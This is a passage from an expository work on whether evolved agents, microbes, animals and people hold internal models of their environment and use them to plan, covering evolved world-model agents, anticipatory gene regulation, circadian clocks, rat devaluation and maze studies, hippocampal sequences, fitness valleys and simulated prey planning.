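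In the original version, gradient descent trained the encoder to reconstruct images and the memory to predict the next code. Risi and Stanley instead evolved all three parts together, using a genetic algorithm with a population of 200 and selecting only for driving performance. After 1,200 generations, the best agent averaged 903 points on 100 new tracks, with a standard deviation of 72. The original averaged 906, with a standard deviation of 21. Both averages are above 900, the score that counts as solving the game, so evolution matched a system whose parts were trained separately for their own tasks, though the evolved agent drove less consistently.

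The evolved encoder passes the decoding test. Risi and Stanley fixed its weights and trained a second network to reconstruct the original images from its codes. The reconstructions showed recognisable stretches of road, while those from a random first-generation encoder did not. The evolved encoder also gave similar codes to scenes that required similar actions, such as a sharp right turn.

The evidence that the memory predicted anything is weaker. Its activity differed most from its average near corners, and Risi and Stanley take this to mean that prediction is particularly important there. But corners are visible in the images, so a memory that only reacted to them would show the same pattern. The controller also received only the memory's internal activity, not its predicted next code, so better predictions would have given an agent no direct advantage.

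Other results from the same game suggest that a memory can help without learning to predict. Ha and Schmidhuber's system averaged 788 points without its memory, while a later reproduction averaged 870 with a memory that had random, untrained weights. Such a network still keeps traces of recent images, and the controller can learn to use them. When Risi and Stanley left both the encoder and the memory random and evolved only the controller, the agent failed to learn to drive, but this result doesn't show which of the two random parts caused the failure.

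A better test would be to train a new driver inside the evolved memory, as Freeman and colleagues did with their models. Risi and Stanley call this an important next step. From their evidence, we know that the agent has useful internal codes and a memory, in an arrangement that humans designed, but we don't know whether it has a model of its environment.

### Accurate perception and useful perception

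The tilted pole and one-sided grid predictions in Freeman and colleagues' work suggest that selection improves a model only where errors reduce success. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the stronger claim that evolution generally favours perceptions that track what things are worth to an organism over perceptions that track what the things are like.

Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman published simulations of this idea in 2010. Animals competed for territories that contained different amounts of a resource. Some perceived the true amounts, while others perceived only a few categories. The accurate animals could die out if detailed perception took too much time or energy, or if the categories suited the resource's worth particularly well.

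Suppose a water hole holds from one to six units of water, with equal probability. An animal does well only with three or four, since less leaves it thirsty and more means the hole has flooded. The animal can distinguish just two categories. If it sorts holes into low (one to three) and high (four to six), a third of the holes in each category are good, so its perception doesn't help it choose. If it sorts them into middling (three and four) and extreme (the rest), every middling hole is good. An animal that sorts the second way does much better, even though it can't tell a nearly dry hole from a flooded one.

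Useful categories do better here only because the animal is limited to two categories. If it could see the exact amount without extra effort, it would choose equally well. The simulations therefore show that selection can favour a useful simplification when perception is limited or uses up resources, but not that accuracy is a disadvantage in itself.

Hoffman and other colleagues went further in 2021 with what they call the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, which compares two strategies for interpreting an ambiguous sensation. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. An animal using the "fitness-only" strategy calculates the expected payoff given that sensation. According to the theorem, the fitness-only strategy consistently does better, and its advantage grows with the number of sensations the animal can distinguish.

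Suppose a distant green patch has a 40 per cent chance of being a poisonous bush worth 0, a 30 per cent chance of being one fruit tree worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance of being another, also worth 10. A brown patch is certain to be a root worth 3. The truth strategy assumes the green patch is the poisonous bush, its most likely identity, and chooses the root. The fitness-only strategy gives the green patch an average worth of 6 and chooses it.

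But an animal that tracked all three probabilities would also go to the green patch. An animal using the truth strategy loses because it ignores its uncertainty, which an accurate reasoner wouldn't do. The theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it seems to have little bearing on whether selection favours accurate beliefs.

The fitness-only strategy also resembles a store of cached values, and it fails in the same way when the value of something changes. Suppose the animal at the water hole needs small amounts (one or two units) in some seasons and large amounts (five or six) in others. An animal that sorts holes into low and high can switch categories with the season, and two thirds of its choices will be good. One that sorts them into middling and extreme must choose extreme in every season, and only half of its choices will be good, so the more accurate categories,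 low and high, are now also more useful.

Marlene Berke, Robert Walter-Terrill, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Brian Scholl tested this point in evolutionary simulations in 2022. The agents' goals could change, but their perceptual systems couldn't change to suit each goal. Selection favoured perceptual systems that represented the world accurately, because accurate perception could serve all the goals, including those for which perception fitted to a single goal was a poor guide.

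This result depends on perception being fixed. If an animal's perception could change with its current need, so that different things stood out when it was hungry than when it was thirsty, a set of useful distortions might work as well as one accurate picture. Even with fixed perception, selection would favour accuracy only about features that affect at least one of the animal's goals.

These simulations also model only perception of the present, so neither Hoffman's side nor Berke's shows that evolution produces agents that predict the results of actions. Of the three tests, they apply the one that measures which facts an observer could decode from an animal's perception. The researchers also supplied the environments, the payoffs and the possible ways of perceiving that selection acted on.

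The same reasoning may still apply to environment models. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve longer and more varied goals must contain more accurate information about transitions. The apple-gathering agents had only one goal, which they could achieve with good predictions for two directions. If each agent had been sent to a different square in every trial, with few real observations on the way, poor predictions for the other two directions would have lowered its score, and selection could have corrected them.

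## Internal models in living organisms

Nobody designed the senses or brains of living organisms, whereas researchers designed those of many of the simulated agents. But biologists can only partly measure an organism's internal states, so they also test how it responds to change. Bacteria are the simplest place to start because they have no brains and mostly inherit the predictions they make.

### Warmth as a sign of low oxygen

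The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the guts of mammals and also in soil and water. When a mammal swallows it, it warms up and then runs short of oxygen as it moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) asked whether the bacterium uses the warmth as a signal to prepare for the loss of oxygen.

They first checked in a computer simulation that selection could produce such a link. Simulated cells evolved networks of genes and proteins in nine kinds of environment. In one of the hardest, food arrived shortly after either of two signals appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. Making the protein that harvested the food used a lot of energy, so a cell did well only if it made the protein at the right time. The best network had 31 links, of which 11 were essential. A protein that broke down quickly acted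 as a timer, delaying the response to one signal until the food was due.

The researchers then warmed real bacteria from 25 to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful. The cells turned down their genes for using oxygen, which makes sense only if oxygen is about to run out. Across the genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to losing oxygen. The correlation between the response to losing oxygen and the response to osmotic stress was only 0.11, and for ultraviolet light it was −0.06, so a general stress reaction is an unlikely explanation.

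Some chemical constraint might still have linked the two responses. To test this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues evolved bacteria in a reversed environment, where oxygen rose and fell 40 minutes after temperature did. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in warm, oxygen-rich conditions increased by more than 50 per cent. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the two responses was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one, so evolution had weakened the link but not removed it.

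Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this associative learning, but the lineage changed, as in the experiment with the mutable gene, and no single cell detected that the order had been reversed. It is also unclear whether the link is a forecast, because losing oxygen switched on the genes that protect against heat, although in nature the heat comes first. A link that works in both directions may just help the cell detect that it is inside an animal.

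### Lactose before maltose

If an organism is really forecasting, an earlier event should prepare it for a later one, but not the reverse. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for this pattern in *E. coli*, which usually encounters the sugar lactose before maltose in the gut. Lactose switched on the maltose genes to about 37 per cent of the level that maltose itself produced, but maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. Cells also grew slightly better on maltose if they had first grown on lactose, while growing on maltose first gave no advantage on lactose. In three populations that had lived on lactose without maltose for 500 generations, the maltose genes responded much less to lactose but still responded normally to maltose.

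Mitchell and colleagues found a similar pattern in wine yeast. Fermentation heats the grape juice first, and damage from reactive oxygen comes later, when the sugar runs out and the yeast changes its metabolism. Mild heat protected the yeast against later oxidative damage far better than mild oxidative damage protected it against heat. They then tested 29 mutant strains, each with a fault in a different gene that heat switched on in advance. About two thirds were more sensitive to oxidative damage but none was significantly more sensitive to heat, so the yeast was making many of the proteins these genes encode before it needed them.

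Such preparation helps only if the second event follows often enough. If making the maltose proteins early reduces a cell's growth by 1 per cent, and having them ready adds 3 per cent when maltose arrives, the link increases average growth if maltose follows lactose more than one time in three. *Biological Prescience* adds that anticipation is most useful when a response takes a long time to prepare.

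Such links are easy to find after the fact, so it helps to predict them first. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) used published measurements of seven nutrients along the gut to predict which nutrients should prepare the cell for which others. Gene activity matched 67 per cent of the predicted links. In one mismatch, galactose shut down the maltose genes even though maltose comes later. Rai and colleagues screened 455 colonies of randomly mutated bacteria and found some in which galactose switched the maltose genes on. These mutants were 12 to 20 per cent less fit than the original strain, which the researchers take as the reason the link never evolved. But the chemical used to mutate the bacteria causes mutations throughout the genome, and one of the altered genes, *crp*, controls many others, so the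 link itself may account for only part of the loss in fitness.

Anticipation also seems to be rare when researchers search for it without a particular habitat in mind. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a search through 203 pairs of growth conditions in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*. Only two pairs showed possible anticipation, and the stronger case probably arose because the bacterium couldn't distinguish amino acids from the short chains of them in gelatin. Many of the 203 pairs may never occur in sequence in nature, so the low count doesn't contradict the results from the gut. But it does suggest that anticipation isn't the most likely explanation when a gene switches on where it isn't needed.

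### Clocks that run without the sun

The most reliable change in most habitats is the cycle of day and night. A circadian clock is an internal rhythm of about 24 hours that continues in a constant environment, and light can reset it. In cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, the clock consists of three proteins. Phosphate groups attach to one of them, KaiC, and come off again about once a day. According to *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, the clock raises production of the photosynthetic machinery just before dawn, so it is ready when light arrives.

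To test whether a clock improves reproduction, Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998), in *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*, grew cyanobacteria strains with different clocks together. Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, report that the strains had natural periods of 23, 25 and 30 hours. The strain with the shortest period outcompeted the others when light and dark alternated in a 22-hour cycle, and the strain with the longest period did so in a 30-hour cycle. A mutant could therefore outcompete the normal strain if its clock matched the light-dark cycle better.

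Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) reports a later experiment in which cyanobacteria with normal clocks grew much faster in a 24-hour day than those with disrupted clocks. They also beat strains whose rhythms faded out, but by a smaller margin. *Spectres of Clock Evolution* points out that strains with clocks had no such advantage in constant light, where there is no dawn to prepare for. A clock may even be a handicap there. In *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria*, researchers grew cyanobacteria in continuous light for 1,200 generations, and mutations in circadian control made one strain much fitter.

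The same species can prepare for winter. The coldest day comes one to two months after the shortest day, so day length can be used to predict cold. Jabbur and Johnson (2025), in *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*, describe experiments in which cells grew at a constant 30°C under days of different lengths. Cells grown under short days survived sudden cold two to three times as well as cells grown under long days. The effect required a working circadian clock and took four to six short days to appear. Cells divide during that time, so parent cells must pass the count of short days to their offspring.

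A circadian clock passes the prediction test because its state at dusk correctly indicates when dawn will come. But the cell's actions don't affect when dawn comes, so the clock captures P(s′ | s) but not the full transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which a planner needs.

### A bacterium that adds up its errors

Bacteria act on their surroundings, if only by swimming to a different place. *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a roughly random direction. When the concentration of food is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so runs toward food last longer. To do this, it has to compare the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago.

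The cell makes this comparison with receptors whose activity, A, causes tumbling. Food lowers the activity. Small chemical tags called methyl groups raise it again. One enzyme adds these tags at a roughly constant rate r, while another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA. If m is the number of tags,

dm/dt = r − bA

The number stops changing only when A = r/b, so the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling at any steady concentration of food. Until then, m adds up the differences between A and r/b over time, which makes it an integrator like the one that cancelled the steady draught. Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues showed in 2000 that the bacterium's adaptation depends on this kind of feedback. In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues varied the amount of the first enzyme, up to about fifty times its normal level. This changed the cells' usual rate of tumbling, but they still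 returned precisely to the new rate after the researchers added an attractant, as we would expect from the internal model principle.

The number of tags reflects the recent concentration of food, so the cell has a memory that an observer could decode. Henry Mattingly, Thierry Emonet and colleagues estimated in 2021 that *E. coli* in a shallow gradient gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second about whether its surroundings are improving. Its memory contains no information about directions it hasn't tried. When a run goes badly, the cell tumbles and tries another direction at random, without comparing where different turns would lead.

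The links between heat and oxygen or lactose and maltose are limited in a similar way. Suppose an engineer altered *E. coli* so that digesting maltose poisoned it. Lactose would still switch on the maltose genes, because the cell stores no prediction of maltose apart from the response. Only selection over later generations could break the link. These microbes act on regularities in their environment, but they have one response for each situation and don't use what they store to compare alternatives.

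### Rats and spoiled food

Rats can change a response in this way within one lifetime. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, those averse to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have stored which pellets the lever produced, and combined this with their new dislike of them.

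The effect of devaluation depends on how much training the rats have had. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets, but not if they had earned 500. Psychologists call pressing that persists after devaluation a habit, and it is what we would expect from a model-free learner.

However, the rats with habits still knew what the lever did. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross (2003) temporarily inactivated a small part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats responded to devaluation again. In *Renewal of Goal Direction With a Context Change After Habit Learning* (2021), Michael Steinfeld and Mark Bouton found that moving rats to a different chamber can have the same effect. The model seems to survive long training, and conditions at the time of the choice affect whether the rat uses it.

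Long training doesn't always produce a habit either. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats two levers that produced different foods. After extended training, these rats still pressed less for the food that had lost its value, while rats with one lever didn't. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long practice. So the number of repetitions is only one influence on whether a habit forms, and Adams's figures of 100 and 500 are specific to his task.

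### Mazes with and without food

Whereas devaluation changes the value of a known outcome, latent learning occurs when an animal learns about a place before finding any reward there. In an experiment reported in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze with fourteen choice points once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group found no food for ten days and made many more errors. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth this group made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

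A basic Q-learner could not do this. After ten days without reward, all its estimates would be zero. The first reward would raise the estimate only for the last choice before the food, and the second would raise the estimate for the choice before that. The estimate for the first choice in the maze would not change until the fourteenth rewarded run. A model-free learner with a memory of its recent choices could credit them all at once, but it would also credit the wrong turns. The simpler explanation is that the rats had learned the layout while wandering.

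The evidence for shortcuts is weaker. In 1946, Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by an indirect path, then blocked it and offered eighteen others. About 36 per cent of the rats chose a path that led almost straight to the food, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. But a lamp stood near the food, so the rats may have headed for the light. In 2013, Roderick Grieves and Paul Dudchenko found that rats could take a shortcut they had used before, but failed to take a new one.

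Mice sometimes find their way round an obstacle without a full map. In *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (2021), Philip Shamash, Tiago Branco and colleagues frightened mice in an arena where a wall blocked the way to a shelter. At first, the mice ran towards the shelter and went round the wall when they met it. Within twenty minutes, they ran straight to the edge of the wall and from there to the shelter. They still ran to that spot after the researchers removed the wall. The mice had apparently memorised a useful place during earlier runs to the shelter. This takes more than a fixed habit, but a mouse that planned with an up-to-date map would have run straight to the shelter.

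### Spiders that choose a route in advance

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by approaching them indirectly. In an experiment that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, a spider sat on a raised platform from which it could see prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To use either route, it had to climb down first and lose sight of the prey. The spiders chose the route that led to the prey more often than expected by chance, so they had to keep something in memory while they walked.

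The information they keep may be quite simple. In 1999, Tarsitano and Richard Andrew recorded where the spiders looked before setting off. The spiders scanned along the horizontal parts of the routes and tended to turn back when they reached a gap, so over time they looked more at the complete route. A spider could choose correctly by heading for whatever it had looked at most. This rule selects the same route as comparing two predicted journeys would, because scanning has already eliminated the broken route. But the spider makes this comparison by moving its eyes over a visible scene, and these experiments don't show that *Portia* could compare routes it remembered from another day.

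Tests of birds also leave it unclear whether the animals look ahead. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that five ravens that had learned to open a box of food with a stone would pick the stone from a tray of objects when the box was absent, up to 17 hours before they could use it. Johan Lind replied in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) with simulations of a learner that doesn't look ahead. The learner chose the stone because leading to food in training had given the stone a high value of its own. To rule this out, researchers could make the food in the box unpalatable before offering the tray.

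### Possible paths in the hippocampus

If an animal compares future paths, its brain should show some trace of them. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is active mainly when the animal is in a certain location. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded these cells in rats that paused at a choice point in a maze. During these pauses, the cells sometimes fired as if the rat were moving down one arm and then the other.

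Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster tested the connection with behaviour in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). Rats searched an open arena with 36 food wells, returning between searches to a home well that changed each day. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take, even if it hadn't gone to that goal from that starting point before. In 2022, John Widloski and Foster reported that when they put barriers in the arena and moved them around, the sequences changed to go round them, which a recording of old journeys would not do so readily.

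Other sequences don't predict where the rat goes next. Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues found this in 2021 in a maze with eight arms, where sequences during pauses mostly represented places where the rat had found food earlier or had not been for a while. They think such sequences help to maintain memories. If so, the sequences may update a model that the rat uses at other times, much as Dyna uses imagined experience to train its stored values. The recordings show that rats represent paths they aren't on, as planning requires, but they don't show that each such sequence is a plan.

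### The two-step task and its critics

Researchers have used the two-step task to measure how far people and animals rely on a model. In the version that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011, the usual transitions occurred 70 per cent of the time and the rare ones 30 per cent, while the chances of reward changed slowly. People's choices showed both model-free and model-based patterns. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would a model-free learner, but this effect was weaker when the reward followed a rare transition, as expected if they were also using a model.

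Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) argued in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that the second pattern doesn't prove planning, especially in animals with long training. Suppose choice A usually leads to stage X and choice B to stage Y. An animal could learn four fixed responses:

| Stage reached last time | Reward | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| X | yes | A |
| X | no | B |
| Y | yes | B |
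| Y | no | A |

If the animal chooses A, arrives at Y through a rare transition and finds a reward, this table makes it choose B next, just as a planner would. But the animal doesn't need to predict where either choice leads, and trial and error could fill in all four rows. In another strategy that Akam and colleagues describe, the animal infers which stage currently pays better and has one habit for each case. This requires a model of sorts, since the animal has to know that the better stage changes from time to time, but the animal still doesn't work out the results of its actions. Akam and colleagues also showed that common statistical analyses of the task can make a model-free learner look partly model-based.

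One remedy is to change the transitions. If A starts to lead mostly to Y, every row of the table becomes wrong. An animal that relies on the table has to relearn all four rows, while a planner only has to update its model of where A and B lead. Akam and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice on a task with such reversals took account of the transitions in their choices. When the researchers briefly silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, the transitions affected the next choice less. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody had found in 2017 that rats on a two-step task mostly behaved like planners, but did so less when the researchers inactivated the hippocampus.

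But the criticism was correct in at least one case. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), Marta Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Mark Walton concluded that their mice had solved a two-step task by inferring which stage was currently good. The opposite error is possible in people. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants clearer instructions in a 2020 study, the participants' choices became almost entirely model-based. Some apparently model-free choices in earlier work may therefore have come from people who were using a model but had misunderstood the task.

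### Between stored values and a full model

These strategies are hard to sort into two kinds partly because an animal can store something in between. Peter Dayan proposed one such store, the successor representation, in 1993. For each state, it records how often the learner can expect to visit every other state later, with distant visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is this expected number of visits, the value of a state is

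V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Suppose each path from the fork passes through a gate, with food worth 1 beyond the left gate and water worth 0.5 beyond the right one. A learner with a successor representation has stored that going left leads to one visit to the food (without discounting). If the food becomes worthless, the learner recalculates the value of going left as 0 and immediately goes right, so it passes the devaluation test.

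Now suppose the food is still good, but an experimenter swaps it with the water and then places the animal at each gate in turn, so that it discovers the swap. A planner can combine the steps and work out that going right leads to the right gate and then to food. The learner with the successor representation has not travelled from the fork since the swap, so it still has left recorded as leading to food, and it goes left. Devaluation alone therefore can't show whether an animal stores each step of a route or only where the route ends.

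Ida Momennejad, Samuel Gershman and colleagues found in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) that people adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in transitions. People seem to combine planning with a successor representation, since pure planning would have handled both changes equally well and a successor representation alone would have failed completely at changes in transitions.

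William de Cothi, Hugo Spiers and colleagues compared people and rats in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022). Both had to reach a hidden goal in an arena where the gaps and barriers kept changing. The researchers ran model-free, model-based and successor-representation algorithms through the same layouts. Both species' routes most resembled those of the successor representation, though people's routes also had features of full planning.

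Planning can also vary in depth. Mehdi Keramati, Dayan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people under time pressure looked fewer steps ahead and used stored values for the steps beyond that. Dolan and Dayan described the same arrangement in game-playing programs. It fits a gradual scale from model-free to model-based control better than it fits two separate systems.

### Animals that keep missing

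Even if model use is treated as a matter of degree, there is evidence for it in only a few species. Rats use a model for a new lever and a habit for a familiar one, people shift between the two depending on how much time they have, and mice and monkeys have shown some planning in the laboratory. Researchers have never run a devaluation test on most organisms, and for many of them, simpler mechanisms explain what biologists have observed.

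One experiment comes close to testing whether frogs use a model to catch flies. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs and other amphibians by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared above them, the frogs struck downwards, and they kept making the same mistake. A planner would have revised its prediction of where a strike would land, and even a Q-learner would have tried something else after enough misses. In this task, the frogs followed an inherited rule that experience didn't change.

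Amphibians can adapt to other changes that their ancestors never faced. Pezzulo and Levin describe tadpoles with eyes that researchers had transplanted to their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still use them to learn tasks that depended on light. Pezzulo and Levin also describe flatworms whose heads broke down in water containing barium. The worms changed the activity of a small number of genes, among tens of thousands, and grew new heads that could function in the water. Pezzulo and Levin regard both as intelligent problem-solving, but neither result requires a prediction. The worms had already been exposed to barium when they adapted to it, since their first heads died before the new ones grew.

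## What this means for planning

The flatworms that adapted to barium lost their heads first. A planner can sometimes avoid a loss like that by choosing another action when its model predicts that the first would kill it. It can also accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because it adds up the predicted results of a whole sequence of actions before taking the first one. A lineage can't do either. It has to produce living organisms at every intermediate stage, and these have to compete with organisms that kept the original traits.

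### Two mutations that help only together

Suppose fruit trees grow on the far side of a cold stream. Mutation A makes an animal cross the stream, and mutation B makes it climb trees. An animal with only A gets cold and can't reach the fruit, while one with only B wastes energy climbing the bare trees on the near side. Each leaves 1 per cent fewer offspring than an animal with neither mutation. An animal with both leaves 10 per cent more.

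A planner that knows about the stream and the trees can decide from the near bank whether to go for the fruit. If crossing the stream has a reward of -1, climbing the tree -1 and eating the fruit 5, the planner predicts a total of 3 and sets off. If it sees a crocodile in the stream, it drops the plan before entering the water.

Biologists call the lineage's problem a fitness valley. *Game changing mutation* (2025) defines one as two peaks in the fitness landscape that are at least two mutations apart, with the second higher than the first and no other peak between them. According to *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (2019), Motoo Kimura was the first to study the basic case, in which two mutations are harmful separately but harmless together. For example, in a folded RNA molecule, a G on one side can pair with a C on the other. Swapping both letters keeps the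 pair, but changing only the G to a C breaks it.

Populations do cross such valleys. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) lists examples from cancers, microbes and the viruses behind successive pandemic waves. How they cross depends largely on population size.

In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread by drift. If there are N asexual individuals and the mutation reduces offspring by a fraction δ, the chance that one new mutant's descendants eventually take over is about

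(e^(2δ) − 1) / (e^(2Nδ) − 1)

With δ at 0.01, this chance is about 1 in 316 in a population of 100, but 1 in 24 billion in a population of 1,000. Once every animal has A, B is useful and can spread by natural selection. But small populations also produce few mutants, so if each mutation arises once per million births, a population of 100 needs about 1.6 million generations to cross.

A large population can cross without A or B ever becoming common. Among a million animals, one new carrier of A appears in each generation, and selection removes about 1 per cent of the existing carriers, so their number settles at around 100, as does the number of B carriers. Each offspring of these 200 carriers has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining the missing mutation, so a double mutant appears about every 5,000 generations. Even with a 10 per cent advantage, only about 18 per cent of double mutants leave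 a lasting line of descendants, so the average wait for one that does is about 28,000 generations. Biologists call this route stochastic tunnelling. It is much quicker than getting both mutations in a single birth, which would happen only once in a million generations. With the same rates, a population of a billion would need only about 28 generations.

Sex can bring A and B together from different parents. If the two genes are far apart in the genome, a quarter of the offspring of an A carrier and a B carrier have both mutations. In our population of a million, such matings would produce a double mutant about every 200 generations. But the double mutant will almost certainly mate with an ordinary animal, and only a quarter of its offspring, about 0.55 on average, will inherit both mutations, so the combination usually disappears. Recombination is more useful if the genes are close together,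 since it then rarely separates them.

Other differences between individuals can also speed up valley crossing. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* (2018) describes a model of HIV by Richard Neher and Boris Shraiman, in which crossing was faster when recombination was rare and background fitness varied widely. A harmful mutation can last longer if it arises in an individual that is otherwise very fit. In the paper's own simulations, differences between genetically identical cells also sped up crossing if they persisted for several generations.

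A smaller gain that is available immediately may be the harder problem for a lineage. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2015) studies populations that can either take a single beneficial mutation or cross a valley to something better. In our population of a million, a mutation that immediately increased offspring by 5 per cent would establish itself in about eleven generations. The double mutant would be twice as advantageous but take thousands of times as long to arrive. A planner could compare the total gain from each path and choose the larger.

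### When looking ahead helps prey

An animal with a good model doesn't always benefit from planning. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves.

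Some prey planned each step by simulating their own moves and the predator's responses, examining up to 5,000 future states. Others acted from habit, choosing a complete path that had worked before and following it to the end whatever the predator did. They favoured the paths that had earned the most reward. Mugan and MacIver took these paths from the planners' successful runs, so that the prey acting from habit wouldn't do worse merely because they had started with worse information.

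In the first experiment, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Planning improved survival more when the prey could see further. But habit did about as well as planning at every range, because the successful routes mostly followed the edges of the grid.

In the second experiment, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit only at the middle levels, where obstacles filled roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the squares. The difference was not significant below about 5 per cent or above about 19 per cent. At the middle levels, the prey could hide behind obstacles or draw the predator away, and the best route depended on what the predator did next. The researchers also limited the prey's view to between one and five squares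 in the layouts with the most varied routes. Planning then did no better than habit had done with a full view.

The layouts where planning helped resemble savannas more than seabeds or coral reefs, by a standard ecological measure of how gaps are distributed. Vertebrates began moving onto land about 380 million years ago. Mugan and MacIver estimate that this let them see 100 times as far, and suggest that planning became more useful as a result. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) adds that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, which favours a fast escape reflex over deliberation.

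The simulation is good evidence that planning beats fixed routes when the best route depends on an opponent. It is weaker evidence that selection would favour planning, because the prey acting from habit couldn't respond to the predator after setting off. A Q-learner could store a value for each combination of prey and predator positions. Prey might also do well with an inborn rule to keep an obstacle between themselves and the predator. Mugan and MacIver tested neither. They also acknowledge that many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that reptiles plan.

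### The costs of planning

One possible reason is the amount of computation planning requires. With four directions available at each step, there are 4,096 possible paths of six moves, so simulated prey limited to 5,000 states could look only about six moves ahead. Safety was at least fourteen moves away, and there are 268 million paths of that length. Following a habit takes the same small amount of computation at each step however long the path is. Mugan and MacIver suggest that mammals and birds may have overcome this limit with larger brains and with warm blood, which speeds up neural computation.

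The simulated predator also waited while the prey planned, whereas a real fish that first sees its attacker at close range may have only about a second to react. The simulation gave the prey a map and a model of the predator, so they didn't have to acquire either.

An animal can reduce these drawbacks by planning only where planning helps. Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habits in enclosed parts of the grid and planned when they entered parts with many connecting routes. These prey survived about as often as those that planned all the time. Rats that pause at choice points may be doing something similar.

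### Evolving a plan inside a model

An evolutionary algorithm can also look ahead if its candidates are sequences of actions and a model of the environment scores them. Engineers often do this with the cross-entropy method, an estimation-of-distribution algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s.

Suppose a cart is standing still and must be at rest 2 metres ahead after two seconds. Each second, it changes its speed by some amount and then travels at the new speed. These two rules are the environment model. A plan is two numbers, the first and second changes of speed. The penalty is the cart's final distance from the target plus its final speed.

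The method starts with a separate bell curve for each number, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. It draws six plans, runs each through the model and keeps the best three:

| First change | Second change | Final position | Final speed | Penalty | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | no |
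| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | no |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | no |

It then fits new bell curves to the survivors. The first change has a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, and the second has a mean of −1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A plan that used these means would reach exactly 2 metres with a remaining speed of 0.33, which is already better than all six candidates. The next cycle draws from the new curves. After several cycles, the plans should be close to the perfect one, which is to speed up by 2 and then slow down by 2. The cart usually carries out only the first action, checks where it is and plans again from there.

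This method uses variation, selection and inheritance, but the cart doesn't move until the cycles are over. If the target moves to 5 metres, the engineer changes one number in the penalty and runs the method again, without any new trials of the cart. A plan that looks bad halfway through can still get the best score, because the method scores only the whole sequence. The search can get stuck if two actions help only in combination, as in the trap with the four forks. But failed plans use only computing time, so the engineer can start again with a larger batch.

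### A simulator without fireballs

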